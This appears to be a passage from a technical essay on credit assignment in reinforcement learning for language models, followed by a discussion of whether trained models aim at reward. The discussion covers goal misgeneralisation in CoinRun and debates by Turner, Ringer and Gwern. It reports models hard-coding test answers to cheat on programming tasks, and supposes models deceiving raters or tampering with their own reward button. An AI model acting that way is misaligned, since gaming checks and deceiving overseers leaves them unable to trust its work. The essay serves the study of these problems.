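Developers often score only the finished answer. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, compares this to teaching a child mathematics by marking the final answer but not the working. Training methods differ in how they divide that single score among hundreds or thousands of tokens.

For example, a model might solve an algebra problem in four steps. It sets up the right equation, makes a sign error, finds and fixes the error by checking its result, and writes the correct answer. Before the first step, its chance of success is 50%. The table shows how this chance changes and how much weight each method gives to the tokens in each step.

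| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Filtered imitation | GRPO, two of four answers correct | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 60% | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Makes a sign error | 20% | +1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Finds and repairs the error | 90% | +1 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Writes the answer | 100% | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |

**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** is the coarsest method. Xiong and colleagues study a version called RAFT, which starts each round from the current model and trains equally on every token of the answers it keeps, so it reinforces the sign error as much as the repair. Other versions restart from the original model each round. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, does this to keep the model from drifting over many rounds, and trains on all the successful attempts collected so far.

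**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) also gives every token in an answer the same weight, but the weight depends on how the model's other answers to the question scored. If the model writes n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, each token t of answer i gets the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

With four answers that are each right or wrong, there are five possible cases:

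| Correct answers out of four | Weight on each token of a correct answer | Weight on each token of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to penalise |

Rare outcomes get large weights, positive for successes and negative for failures. If all four answers get the same score, they provide no training signal.

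Uniform credit, like plain REINFORCE, is right only on average. Suppose that after setting up the equation, the model makes the sign error half the time. It recovers from the error in one case out of five, and always succeeds if it avoids it. In 100 such attempts, GRPO's weights of +1 and −1 reward the error ten times and penalise it forty times, so the error becomes less likely. Filtered imitation also makes it less likely, because only 10 of the 60 successes contain it. But both methods reinforce the error in the fifth of cases where the model recovers from it, and in a small batch these cases can outnumber the rest. Both methods also reinforce the repair, which the model would get no training on if the trainer discarded every answer containing a mistake.

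**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) can distinguish the error from the repair. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from the text so far. PPO usually adds up the present and later TD errors, written δ, with decreasing weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting λ determines how much later steps affect a token's credit. With λ at 0 and a perfect critic, the sign error gets −0.4. With λ and γ both at 1, the error's credit is the final return minus the critic's prediction before the error, or 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. A critic alone therefore does not ensure that a wrong step in a correct answer gets negative credit. At λ = 0.95, a repair 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%, so the error's credit stays close to −0.4.

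PPO's other component limits how far the policy can move on reused attempts. Let s be the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The trainer then maximises

$$\min\big(s_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain in the objective. GRPO uses the same clipping but has no critic, which saves memory and computation.

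Learned critics can be inaccurate. A critic is trained on one score for a long answer and must estimate how each part affected that score. The policy also changes while the critic is learning. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source system for training agents, describes PPO's critic as chasing a moving target.

**VinePPO** replaces the critic's prediction with a direct estimate. The trainer returns to an intermediate point in an answer, lets the model continue several times, and counts how many continuations succeed. Returning to an earlier point is easy in text because the trainer only has to feed the beginning of the answer back to the model. With nine continuations from the point before the sign error and nine from the point after it, the estimated change in the chance of success would be −0.4, with a standard error of about 0.21. The estimate would usually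 have the correct sign, but estimating the chance of success at the start and after each of the first three steps would take 36 extra continuations for one answer.

**Step-level rewards** score each step of a solution. The scores can come from people, from a model trained on people's scores, or from how often continuations from that step reach the right answer. Adding a bonus for every correct step encourages the model to pad its solutions. If each correct step earns 0.1 and the right answer earns 1, a correct solution with twenty trivial steps earns 3, while one with four steps earns 1.4. Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success avoids this problem. If that chance starts at 0.5 and reaches 1 with the right answer, the rewards add up to 0.5 however many steps the solution has.

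### Filtered imitation against reinforcement learning in mathematics

*Agent Q* (2024), which trained agents to use websites, reported that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text, particularly in reasoning. A later comparison by Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampled four answers to each problem, and tuned each method's settings separately. They measured the average percentage of correct answers on three mathematics tests.

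| Method | Uses failed answers | Corrects for reused answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | yes | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | yes | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to filtered imitation (RAFT). It does this to correct for answers becoming slightly out of date as the trainer takes several update steps on each batch. The correction closes 3.8 points of the 4.0-point gap between RAFT and GRPO for the Qwen model, and 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gap for the Llama model. Most of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation therefore comes from handling reused answers better. Clipping is essential, because using the ratio without it did worse than plain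 RAFT.

PPO, the only method in the table with a learned critic, scored below both GRPO and RAFT++, so the table does not support the idea that finer credit helps. This is weak evidence against finer credit in general, because an inaccurate critic would produce the same result.

### What failed answers contribute

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and ended slightly behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety. When the model learned only from correct answers, its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over different tokens, fell quickly. The model then produced fewer new approaches to learn from.

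They tested this explanation by loosening the clipping in one direction, so that a token's probability could rise by 28% instead of 20% before its update stopped. This kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++ in the later rounds, even though it still didn't train on failed answers. Learning from failures may therefore help partly by preserving variety, which looser clipping can also do.

Training on failures can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues gave REINFORCE a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If all four answers to a question are wrong, this update makes each of them less likely, with no correct answer to reinforce. Leaving out such questions improved REINFORCE considerably, while leaving out questions with only correct answers did little. Leaving out both kinds produced the best averages in the study, 56.4 and 28.5, each only 0.1 points above GRPO's.

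They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores questions with only wrong answers. But subtracting the group average from the reward also gives such questions a weight of zero, and in their experiments that change alone did not improve REINFORCE. The subtraction also changes the weights for every question with unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the test does not isolate the effect of ignoring questions with only wrong answers.

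When training reuses old attempts, negative weights can also cause runaway updates, as in the key-and-door example. Removing the failed attempts prevents this, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes, but the trainer then has to collect new attempts sooner.

### What fresh attempts contribute

Many comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning change both the training method and the source of the answers. The supervised model learns from answers written by people or another model, while the reinforcement-learning model learns from its own. These comparisons provide little evidence about filtered imitation, which also uses the model's own answers.

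In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) separated the two factors and measured how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, either with GRPO or with supervised training on answers from outside sources. They then tested it on unrelated skills such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming. GRPO left these skills almost unchanged. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing old skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

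On the chemistry questions they compared four methods:

| | Only correct answers | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from outside | supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. The two methods in the top row preserved old skills about equally well, and the two in the bottom row forgot more. Training on fresh answers reduced forgetting here, while training on failed answers made no difference. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 amounts to copying the model's own correct answers, so filtered imitation belongs with reinforcement learning in this test, as long as the trainer keeps collecting new answers. A concurrent study by Lai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but attributed this to negative examples,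 an explanation that this result contradicts.

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on its own answers changes less. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a second correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If it copies its own correct answers exactly, it will give them 75% and 25% of the time. If it copies an outside expert who always gives the second answer, it will always give that one. Both resulting models are always correct, but their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old model, the measure Shenfeld and colleagues use, is 0.92 after copying its own answers and 2.30 after copying the expert. They prove that filtering a model's own answers gives the smallest possible KL divergence among all policies that always succeed. They also prove, under assumptions about the set of possible policies, that policy-gradient training with pass/fail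 rewards ends at the successful policy closest to the old model.

The KL divergence from the old model predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in a small image-recognition task and 0.71 in the language models. The small task also made it possible to calculate the correct labels closest to the old model's behaviour, and supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Copying the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning worked as well as reinforcement learning itself, so the choice of answers to train on mattered more than the training algorithm.

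The proofs concern the divergence of the new policy from the old, but the divergence in the opposite direction was the best predictor of forgetting. The divergence used in the proofs predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93 in the small task. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

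Fresh answers may also improve performance on the new task. Swamy and colleagues studied this by training models to write summaries with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The offline version used pairs ranked by people. The online version first trained a reward model on those pairs, then had the policy write 25 new summaries of each text and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the new pair. Both versions used the same optimiser and settings, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the summaries from online training.

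This result is puzzling because a reward model trained on the old human judgments labels all the fresh summaries, so they add no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, with equally expressive policies and reward models, the two versions should give the same result. They also found that nearly tripling the number of texts used for the online step barely helped, so the amount of fresh data does not explain the gap.

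They propose that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so the reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and the policy then has to search only among the ways of writing that satisfy it. In support, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A reward model that had to judge a summary by adding up scores for individual tokens predicted human preferences less accurately than one that gave the whole summary a single score. Credit for individual tokens is therefore harder to learn from labels that apply only to complete answers.

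The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a study of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. Reinforcement learning, especially PPO, generalised better than supervised fine-tuning when the experimenters changed the meaning of the task or the conditions under which the robot carried it out. When they changed only the visual appearance, the two methods did about equally well. Comparisons like this can show that one training method generalises better, but to find out why, researchers have to vary the source of the data separately from the training method, as Shenfeld and colleagues did.

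### Long agent tasks

A software agent may take dozens of actions before it receives a score, but uniform credit can still work. Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a web browser, using a form of GRPO that gives every token in an attempt of up to 30 steps the same advantage. The model had first copied 412 successful attempts by a much larger teacher model.

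| Model | Average success rate on three web benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model before training | 38.1% |
| After copying 412 teacher attempts | 52.0% |
| After further training with GRPO | 68.4% |
| Teacher, with 235 billion parameters | 61.2% |

The small model outperformed its teacher after reinforcement learning, but this training also used about 2,200 tasks, so the improvement over copying does not measure the effect of the update rule alone. The initial copying also mattered, because the model stayed below 40% on the evaluation set with GRPO alone but reached over 50% when it started from the copied attempts. Peng and colleagues had kept only the shortest successful attempt at each task, because short attempts tend to contain fewer mistakes and recoveries. This is a simple way to reduce the number of wrong steps that a model copies.

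For programming, the researchers tried a more precise way of choosing what to copy. The data consisted of 107,185 attempts by large teacher models to fix problems in real software, averaging 47.5 turns each. In 32,536 of them, the final program failed its tests. Ordinary filtered imitation would discard all of these failed attempts, although many contain useful work, such as finding the file that causes the problem.

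Peng and colleagues gave each failed attempt and its test result back to the teacher that had produced it, and asked the teacher to estimate the chance of success at key points in the attempt. They filled in the values between these points and, as in TD learning, set each step's credit to the change in the estimated chance of success.

The student model then copied only the parts in which every step raised the estimate by at least 0.05. Suppose the estimates for an attempt are 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. The first two steps raise the estimate by 0.15 and 0.20, so the student learns to copy them. It still reads the rest of the earlier text as context but does not learn to copy the steps that led to the failure. GRPO would instead have made every step of this attempt less likely if other attempts in its group had succeeded.

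For successful attempts, by contrast, the method has the student copy every action, including wrong turns that the teacher later corrected. A trainer could leave out those mistakes by applying the same estimates to successes, but might also remove the context that makes a recovery useful.

The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 30-billion-parameter model, are encouraging but not conclusive. After copying about 32,000 successful attempts, it solved 59.3% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. Adding selected parts of about 32,000 failed attempts raised this to 61.2%. But this also doubled the number of attempts used in training, which may explain some of the gain. In a separate test with successful attempts only, doubling the number from 1,024 to 2,048 raised the score from 50.3% to 52.8%. The collection contained enough successful attempts to train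 a model on 64,000 of them, and that comparison would have shown whether failed attempts contribute anything that additional successful ones don't.

The estimates are also hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues define them as the chance of success given the history and the outcome, but that chance is zero if the outcome is failure. The teacher is instead estimating in hindsight how promising the attempt looked. Peng and colleagues regard the estimates as well calibrated because 98.9% rose and then fell, but a teacher given a failed outcome would probably lower its estimates towards the end anyway. A stronger test would be to restore the software to an intermediate state, as VinePPO does with text, and count how often the agent succeeds from there.

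### Denser feedback for software agents

*Orchard* also compares several kinds of feedback during reinforcement learning, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The basic method uses only the test result. It generates up to 16 attempts at each problem and tries to select eight that include three to five successes, so that the attempts in a group don't all get the same score.

One alternative, on-policy distillation, adds a signal for every token by comparing the probabilities that the student and a stronger teacher give it. It is called on-policy because the student writes the text and the teacher only evaluates it. Another alternative uses a language model to score how carefully the agent worked, with 85% of the score based on how well the agent tested its own solution. This reflects more than the outcome, but it is still a single score for the whole attempt.

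| Training | Problems solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Teacher's token signal alone | up to 66.1% |
| Test result, with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| Test result and teacher's token signal | 69.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the judgment of the agent's work | 69.7% |

The last three rows differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, or three of the 500 problems, so they provide little evidence that denser feedback improves the final success rate. But the token signal matched the balanced groups without the extra attempts they require.

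Value estimates helped more when Peng and colleagues used them to choose among finished attempts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter value model on the outcomes of attempts from 20 earlier experiments and used it to select the best of six new attempts at each problem. This raised the success rate from 69.7% to 73.0%, while a perfect selector would have reached 82.4%. The value model was trained on a fixed collection of attempts, so it did not have to keep up with a changing policy as PPO's critic does. Peng and colleagues suggest also using it to assign credit during training, but they tested only selection.

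How much a model has copied beforehand may also affect what reinforcement learning adds. Peng and colleagues started from two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, one trained on 512 attempts and the other on the full collection. They tested both on familiar kinds of problems and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses other programming languages. Reinforcement learning raised the lightly trained version from 48.1% to 50.1% on familiar problems and from 22.0% to 28.7% on the multilingual ones. It raised the heavily trained version from 64.3% to 67.5% on familiar problems but made it slightly worse on the multilingual ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that extensive copying leaves less variety for reinforcement learning to build on. Even so, the heavily trained version scored 51.0% on the multilingual test before reinforcement learning, far above the other version's 28.7% afterward.

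## What it means for a model to aim at reward

The objector's claim in 2023 was about what a model aims for, whereas benchmark scores measure how often it succeeds. "Aim" can mean at least three things here, and the choice of training method matters differently for each.

### Three senses of aiming at reward

Suppose the trained key-and-door agent now fetches the key and opens the door in nearly every attempt. Someone who says that it aims at reward could mean any of these:

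- **Reward selected it.** The agent behaves this way because such behaviour scored well in training. This is a fact about its history.
- **It pursues something that went with reward.** The agent acts so as to get the door open. In training the open door and the reward always came together, so pursuing one brought the other.
- **It is reward-seeking.** The agent chooses actions because it expects them to be scored highly, and the open door matters only as a way to get the score.

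Both training methods use reward to select policies, including a policy that only copies its own successes. We can't infer from this whether the agent aims to open the door, aims for a high score or has no aim, since it might just be repeating actions that used to work. We can't tell from its behaviour in training either, because in all of these cases it fetches the key and opens the door.

### Outcome devaluation in animals

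Psychologists have a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, which makes the pressing a goal-directed action, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the pressing, which makes it a habit. Anthony Dickinson and other researchers tell the two apart by changing the value of the food.

In the experiment, the animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, either by pairing it with illness or by letting the animal eat its fill. Finally, the animal gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers food, so the animal can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less, it must have combined what it knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food.

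Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson used a version with two actions in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Thirsty rats had to pull a chain and press a lever, in a fixed order, to get sucrose. Some rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, immediately after a single training session, and others received it after a delay. The delay makes it harder to connect the illness with the sucrose. Since both groups received the same drug, a difference between them in the next day's test would reflect the value of the sucrose and not the effects of the drug.

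The amount of training can change whether an animal keeps working for a reward it no longer wants. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank their fill of either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Those with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour. But *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a finding by Adams, replicated many times, that extensive rewarded training turns a goal-directed action into a habit that is insensitive to devaluation of the reward.

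The test must be run without food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1, but enhanced by D2, receptor antagonists* describes rats that kept pressing the lever after devaluation but checked the food tray less often, so they had evidently learned that the food was bad. Once pressing delivered food again, the comparison rats, which had received saline instead of a dopamine-blocking drug, pressed less, so a test with food would have made their habit look like a goal-directed action.

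Researchers have found it difficult to predict from training alone whether an animal will acquire goal-directed control or a habit. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that goal-directed control depends on experiencing a strong correlation between how often the animal responds and how often it is rewarded. Garr, Bushra and colleagues varied this correlation across groups of rats, but every group was goal-directed.

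### A version for trained models

To run this kind of test on a model, a tester stops all training, changes what is rewarded, tells the model about the change, and watches whether its behaviour changes. For the key-and-door agent, the tester might say that an open door now scores 0 and sitting on a bench scores 1. To distinguish habit from the pursuit of an open door, the tester can also move the key to another room and show the agent where it is.

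| Agent | The key has moved | The bench now scores 1 and the door 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts from habit | goes to the old room | opens the door |
| Pursues the open door | fetches the key from the new room | opens the door |
| Seeks reward | fetches the key from the new room | sits on the bench |

A model that doesn't change its behaviour may have failed to understand the announcement, so the tester needs separate evidence that the model understood it. The rats' visits to the food tray provided such evidence. With a model, the tester could, for instance, ask it to predict the score of each action.

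A change in behaviour is also ambiguous, because a language model trained to follow instructions may take the new scoring as a request to sit on the bench. To rule this out, the tester can tell the model that the user still wants the door open. If the model sits on the bench anyway, obedience to the user is no longer a good explanation.

### Four kinds of agent under the test

The simplest agent is a lookup table that lists one action for each state. It has no input for the announcement, so it acts as before. If the designers made the announcement part of the state, the agent would have to use rows of the table that training had never filled in.

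The entries in a table of Q-values are estimates of future reward, but the table doesn't record which outcome each estimate came from. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* turns the rat experiment into a task for a simulated learner, in which pressing the lever and then entering the food tray earns a reward of 1 and any other order earns nothing. Pairing the food with poison then changes its reward to −1. If we treat each press and tray entry as one attempt, the lever press has a Q-value near 1 after training. The agent doesn't press the lever while it learns about the poison, so this value stays near 1, and the agent presses as before in the test.

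A planner predicts where its actions lead and uses a reward model to score the predicted outcomes. Once its reward model assigns −1 to the food, it predicts that pressing leads to the food, for a total of −1, and stops pressing. The announcement about the bench has the same immediate effect if it changes the reward model. If the reward model is a fixed network trained on old scores, the planner will keep opening the door, taking into account where the key is. In that case it pursues whatever the reward model scores highly, which may be something that merely accompanied reward in training.

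A return-conditioned model changes its behaviour at once if the user asks for a return of 0 instead of 1, so reward seems to guide it explicitly. But it has learned which actions went with each return under the old scoring, so after the announcement it still goes to the door when asked for 1. It also produces a return of 0 on request, which counts against calling it reward-seeking.

The table of Q-values fails the test, even though Q-learning was the objector's clearest example of assigning credit by state. So a method can assign credit well without producing an aim that responds to news about reward. A language model can at least read the announcement, so it could pass or fail whether it was trained with policy gradients or filtered imitation.

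### From credit assignment to a goal

The objector did not spell out why credit assignment should give a model an aim. One way to fill in the argument has three premises:

1. Credit assignment over time makes a policy reach rewarded states from many starting points.
2. A policy can do this only if it represents those states as goals.
3. What it represents is reward itself, and not the thing that carried the reward in training.

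All three are needed to conclude that credit assignment produces a reward-seeking model. Without the last, we can conclude only that the model pursues something that was correlated with reward.

The premise about starting points depends on whether training connects them to the reward, as the log did in the five-state example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning in an environment without enough variety tends to memorise sequences of actions that fail when conditions change. Credit assignment can reduce how much data a policy needs, but the variety has to come from the environment.

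The premise about representation fails for a simple maze. Suppose the maze has 100 squares, one of which contains a piece of cheese. An agent can reach the cheese from anywhere by following a table that lists the right direction for each of the other 99 squares, yet nothing in the table refers to the cheese. If someone moves the cheese, many of the directions become wrong. An agent that represented the cheese's location as its goal would need to update only that location.

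The premise is more plausible for a network that has to handle thousands of mazes it has never seen, because it can't store directions for each. Langosco and colleagues offer a way to judge from behaviour whether a policy has a goal. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

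The left-hand sum gives the probability of the trajectory if the policy pursues some goal R, averaged over possible goals, and the right-hand sum gives it if the policy follows some fixed rule d, averaged over possible rules. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. In a small grid, a policy that travelled competently to where its goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

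This measure is based only on behaviour, so it could also class the table of 99 directions as goal-directed, since an agent following the table moves as if it were looking for the cheese. Reliably reaching a place is evidence of a goal, but it doesn't show whether or how the policy represents that place.

### What the CoinRun agent learned

The best-known experiments on the third premise use CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, whose critic assigns credit over time, on program-generated levels with varied layouts. During training, they always placed the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

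When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation: a policy stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different objective from the one the trainer rewarded.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. In 50,000 test levels the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A policy that picks at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down got it 55.50% of the time, just by running into it. The gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance, but the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and getting unstuck, which could explain the gap. In one level the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible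 behind it.

The equations explain how this can happen. Suppose R is the reward for the coin and R′ is an imaginary reward for reaching the end of the level. In training the two are equal in every attempt, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R'(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

An agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level would get the same updates. Filtering for high-reward attempts would keep the same attempts for both, and Q-learning would receive the same reward at each step. Better credit assignment can't separate the two goals, because it only distributes the reward among actions, and the reward doesn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Which goal the network ends up pursuing depends on which it learns more easily.

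A little variety in training makes a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. The added incentive was small. If an agent that runs to the end gets 59% of the randomly placed coins (Armstrong and colleagues' figure) and all of the others, it succeeds in 99.2% of training levels by this estimate, less than one percentage point below an agent that always gets the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

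The critic and the policy had learned different objectives. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference, even though the agent had been trained with a reward for reaching it. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end, where the critic's estimate was highest. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The policy's tendency to move right was enough to finish levels that the agent had never seen, which also weakens the premise about representation.

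In another of their tasks, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Credit assignment had made picking up keys more likely because keys led to chests, and the agent kept doing it when extra keys had no use. Successful credit assignment can therefore lead an agent to pursue the steps toward reward for their own sake.

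These results are strong evidence against inferring a model's aim from the reward it earned in training. They are weaker evidence that the agent didn't seek reward, because no one could tell it that reaching the end of the level no longer earned reward. A reward-seeking agent that falsely believed the reward was at the end would also have run there. The critic and the policy disagreed, which makes a single mistaken belief of this kind less likely. But a network that sees only the pixels of one game has little chance to form any idea of being scored, so CoinRun can't show what a language model would do if told that its trained behavior no longer earned reward.

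### Whether reward is a target at all

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that researchers had been drawing the wrong conclusion from the word "reward". He claimed that, under policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that the reward function should not be read as a statement of how good different outcomes are. Reward changes the network so that some actions become more likely in some situations.

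In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each update strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates, and it considers pressing the button itself. By then it judges plans by how well they get rubbish into bins. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

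Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner denied that they apply, because they require the agent to try everything often enough. He compared this requirement to a learning procedure that forces a person to travel across the world for a highly rewarding drug. People can decline to try the drug, and an intelligent agent can likewise avoid the experience that would change what it values.

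He also rejected the argument that selecting for reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but few people make it their goal. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the object and reaching red things.

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) points out that the training program scores an episode only after the model has finished acting, so in this standard arrangement the model never receives the score. Ringer contrasts the familiar picture of giving a dog a biscuit when it sits with that of breeding from the dogs that sit and killing the rest. Breeding eventually produces dogs that sit on command, even though no dog gets a biscuit. On this reading the CoinRun result is unsurprising, since the reward selected equally for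 moving towards the coin and for always moving right.

Ringer allows that training can produce goals or deception. Human raters can approve of bad behaviour by mistake and so reinforce it directly. Training can also favour a model that pursues some internal goal closely correlated with approval, and such a model might deceive people to achieve it. But Ringer considers it obvious that the goal won't be "get more reward", because the model doesn't observe any reward.

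A model could aim at reward without ever observing it, just as people pursue things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after death. A language model that has read about graders and scores can represent its own score without receiving it. Turner's account of the update doesn't rule this out either. In the REINFORCE formula, the return only scales the change to the parameters, but the formula doesn't specify what computations the changed network will perform. If thoughts about the score contribute to a successful attempt, the update can strengthen them too.

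### A policy that learns from reward

The writer Gwern objected that even plain policy gradients can produce an agent for which reward is the target. The argument uses a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays. A simple network with no input learns by REINFORCE to pull the left arm. If training stops and the arms are swapped, it keeps pulling left forever. A second network, which has a memory, is trained the same way, except that it sees the rewards of its earlier pulls and the arms are swapped occasionally. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong arm a few times and then switches to the other, even though its parameters are fixed.

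We can calculate when the agent should change arms. Suppose the better arm pays 75% of the time, the other pays 25%, and the arms swap with a probability of 1% after each pull. After a long run of wins, each failure on the same arm triples the odds that the arms have swapped. The probability that the other arm is now better is about 5% after one failure, 15% after two, 35% after three and 61% after four, so the best policy changes arms after four failures in a row. REINFORCE contains no model of swaps, but it favors networks that behave as if they had made this calculation.

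Such a network passes a form of the devaluation test, using the failures as its information. Filtered imitation could also produce one. If the state includes the history of rewards, exact imitation of successes multiplies the probability of each choice by Q/V for that history. This makes switching arms more likely after four failures, when switching has the higher Q. Either training method can therefore create a second learning process inside the network, which uses reward even if the outer process only adjusts parameters.

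It remains unclear whether the network pursues reward or the displayed number, because the two are the same in training. If a tester displayed false rewards while the training program recorded the true ones, the network, with its weights fixed, would follow the display. The network changes arms after failures, which shows that it responds to information about reward, but this leaves the same kind of ambiguity as the one between the coin and the end of the level.

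Gwern also used Turner's example of evolution to make a counterargument. Evolution doesn't plan, yet it produced humans who do, so a trained system need not resemble the method that trained it. This is compatible with Turner's point that evolution produced creatures that plan in pursuit of food, friends and children, which went with genetic fitness. Together the two arguments make it plausible that training can produce a capable planner whose goals are things that accompanied reward.

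Another reply is that developers also select among algorithms. They try many and keep those whose policies earn high reward, so the surviving algorithms might favour reward-seeking even if no single update does. Turner thought this pressure was probably too weak to make policies care about reward. Like training, it also can't distinguish a coin-seeker from an agent that runs right if the coin is always at the end. But if the benchmarks include many tasks with different scoring rules, and describe the rules to the model, developers will keep methods that produce models that read the rules and act on them, which is the behaviour that the devaluation test measures.

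Critics have since pointed to language models that cheat on programming tasks as evidence that reward is the target after all. Turner answered that a model that hard-codes the expected test answers has found an unintended way to pass, which differs from pursuing reward for its own sake. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Cheating alone doesn't meet that standard, because a habit of making tests pass would also produce it. A further experiment would be needed to tell whether the model is pursuing reward or following such a habit, such as telling it that the tests no longer affect its score and seeing whether it still hard-codes the answers.

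Turner has nevertheless withdrawn one of his original arguments, that an agent learns about reward only late in training, after it has come to care about other things. He now accepts that this doesn't fit language models. They are trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about the score can occur from the first attempt, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them along with whatever else led to success. He considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

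## Which motives reward strengthens

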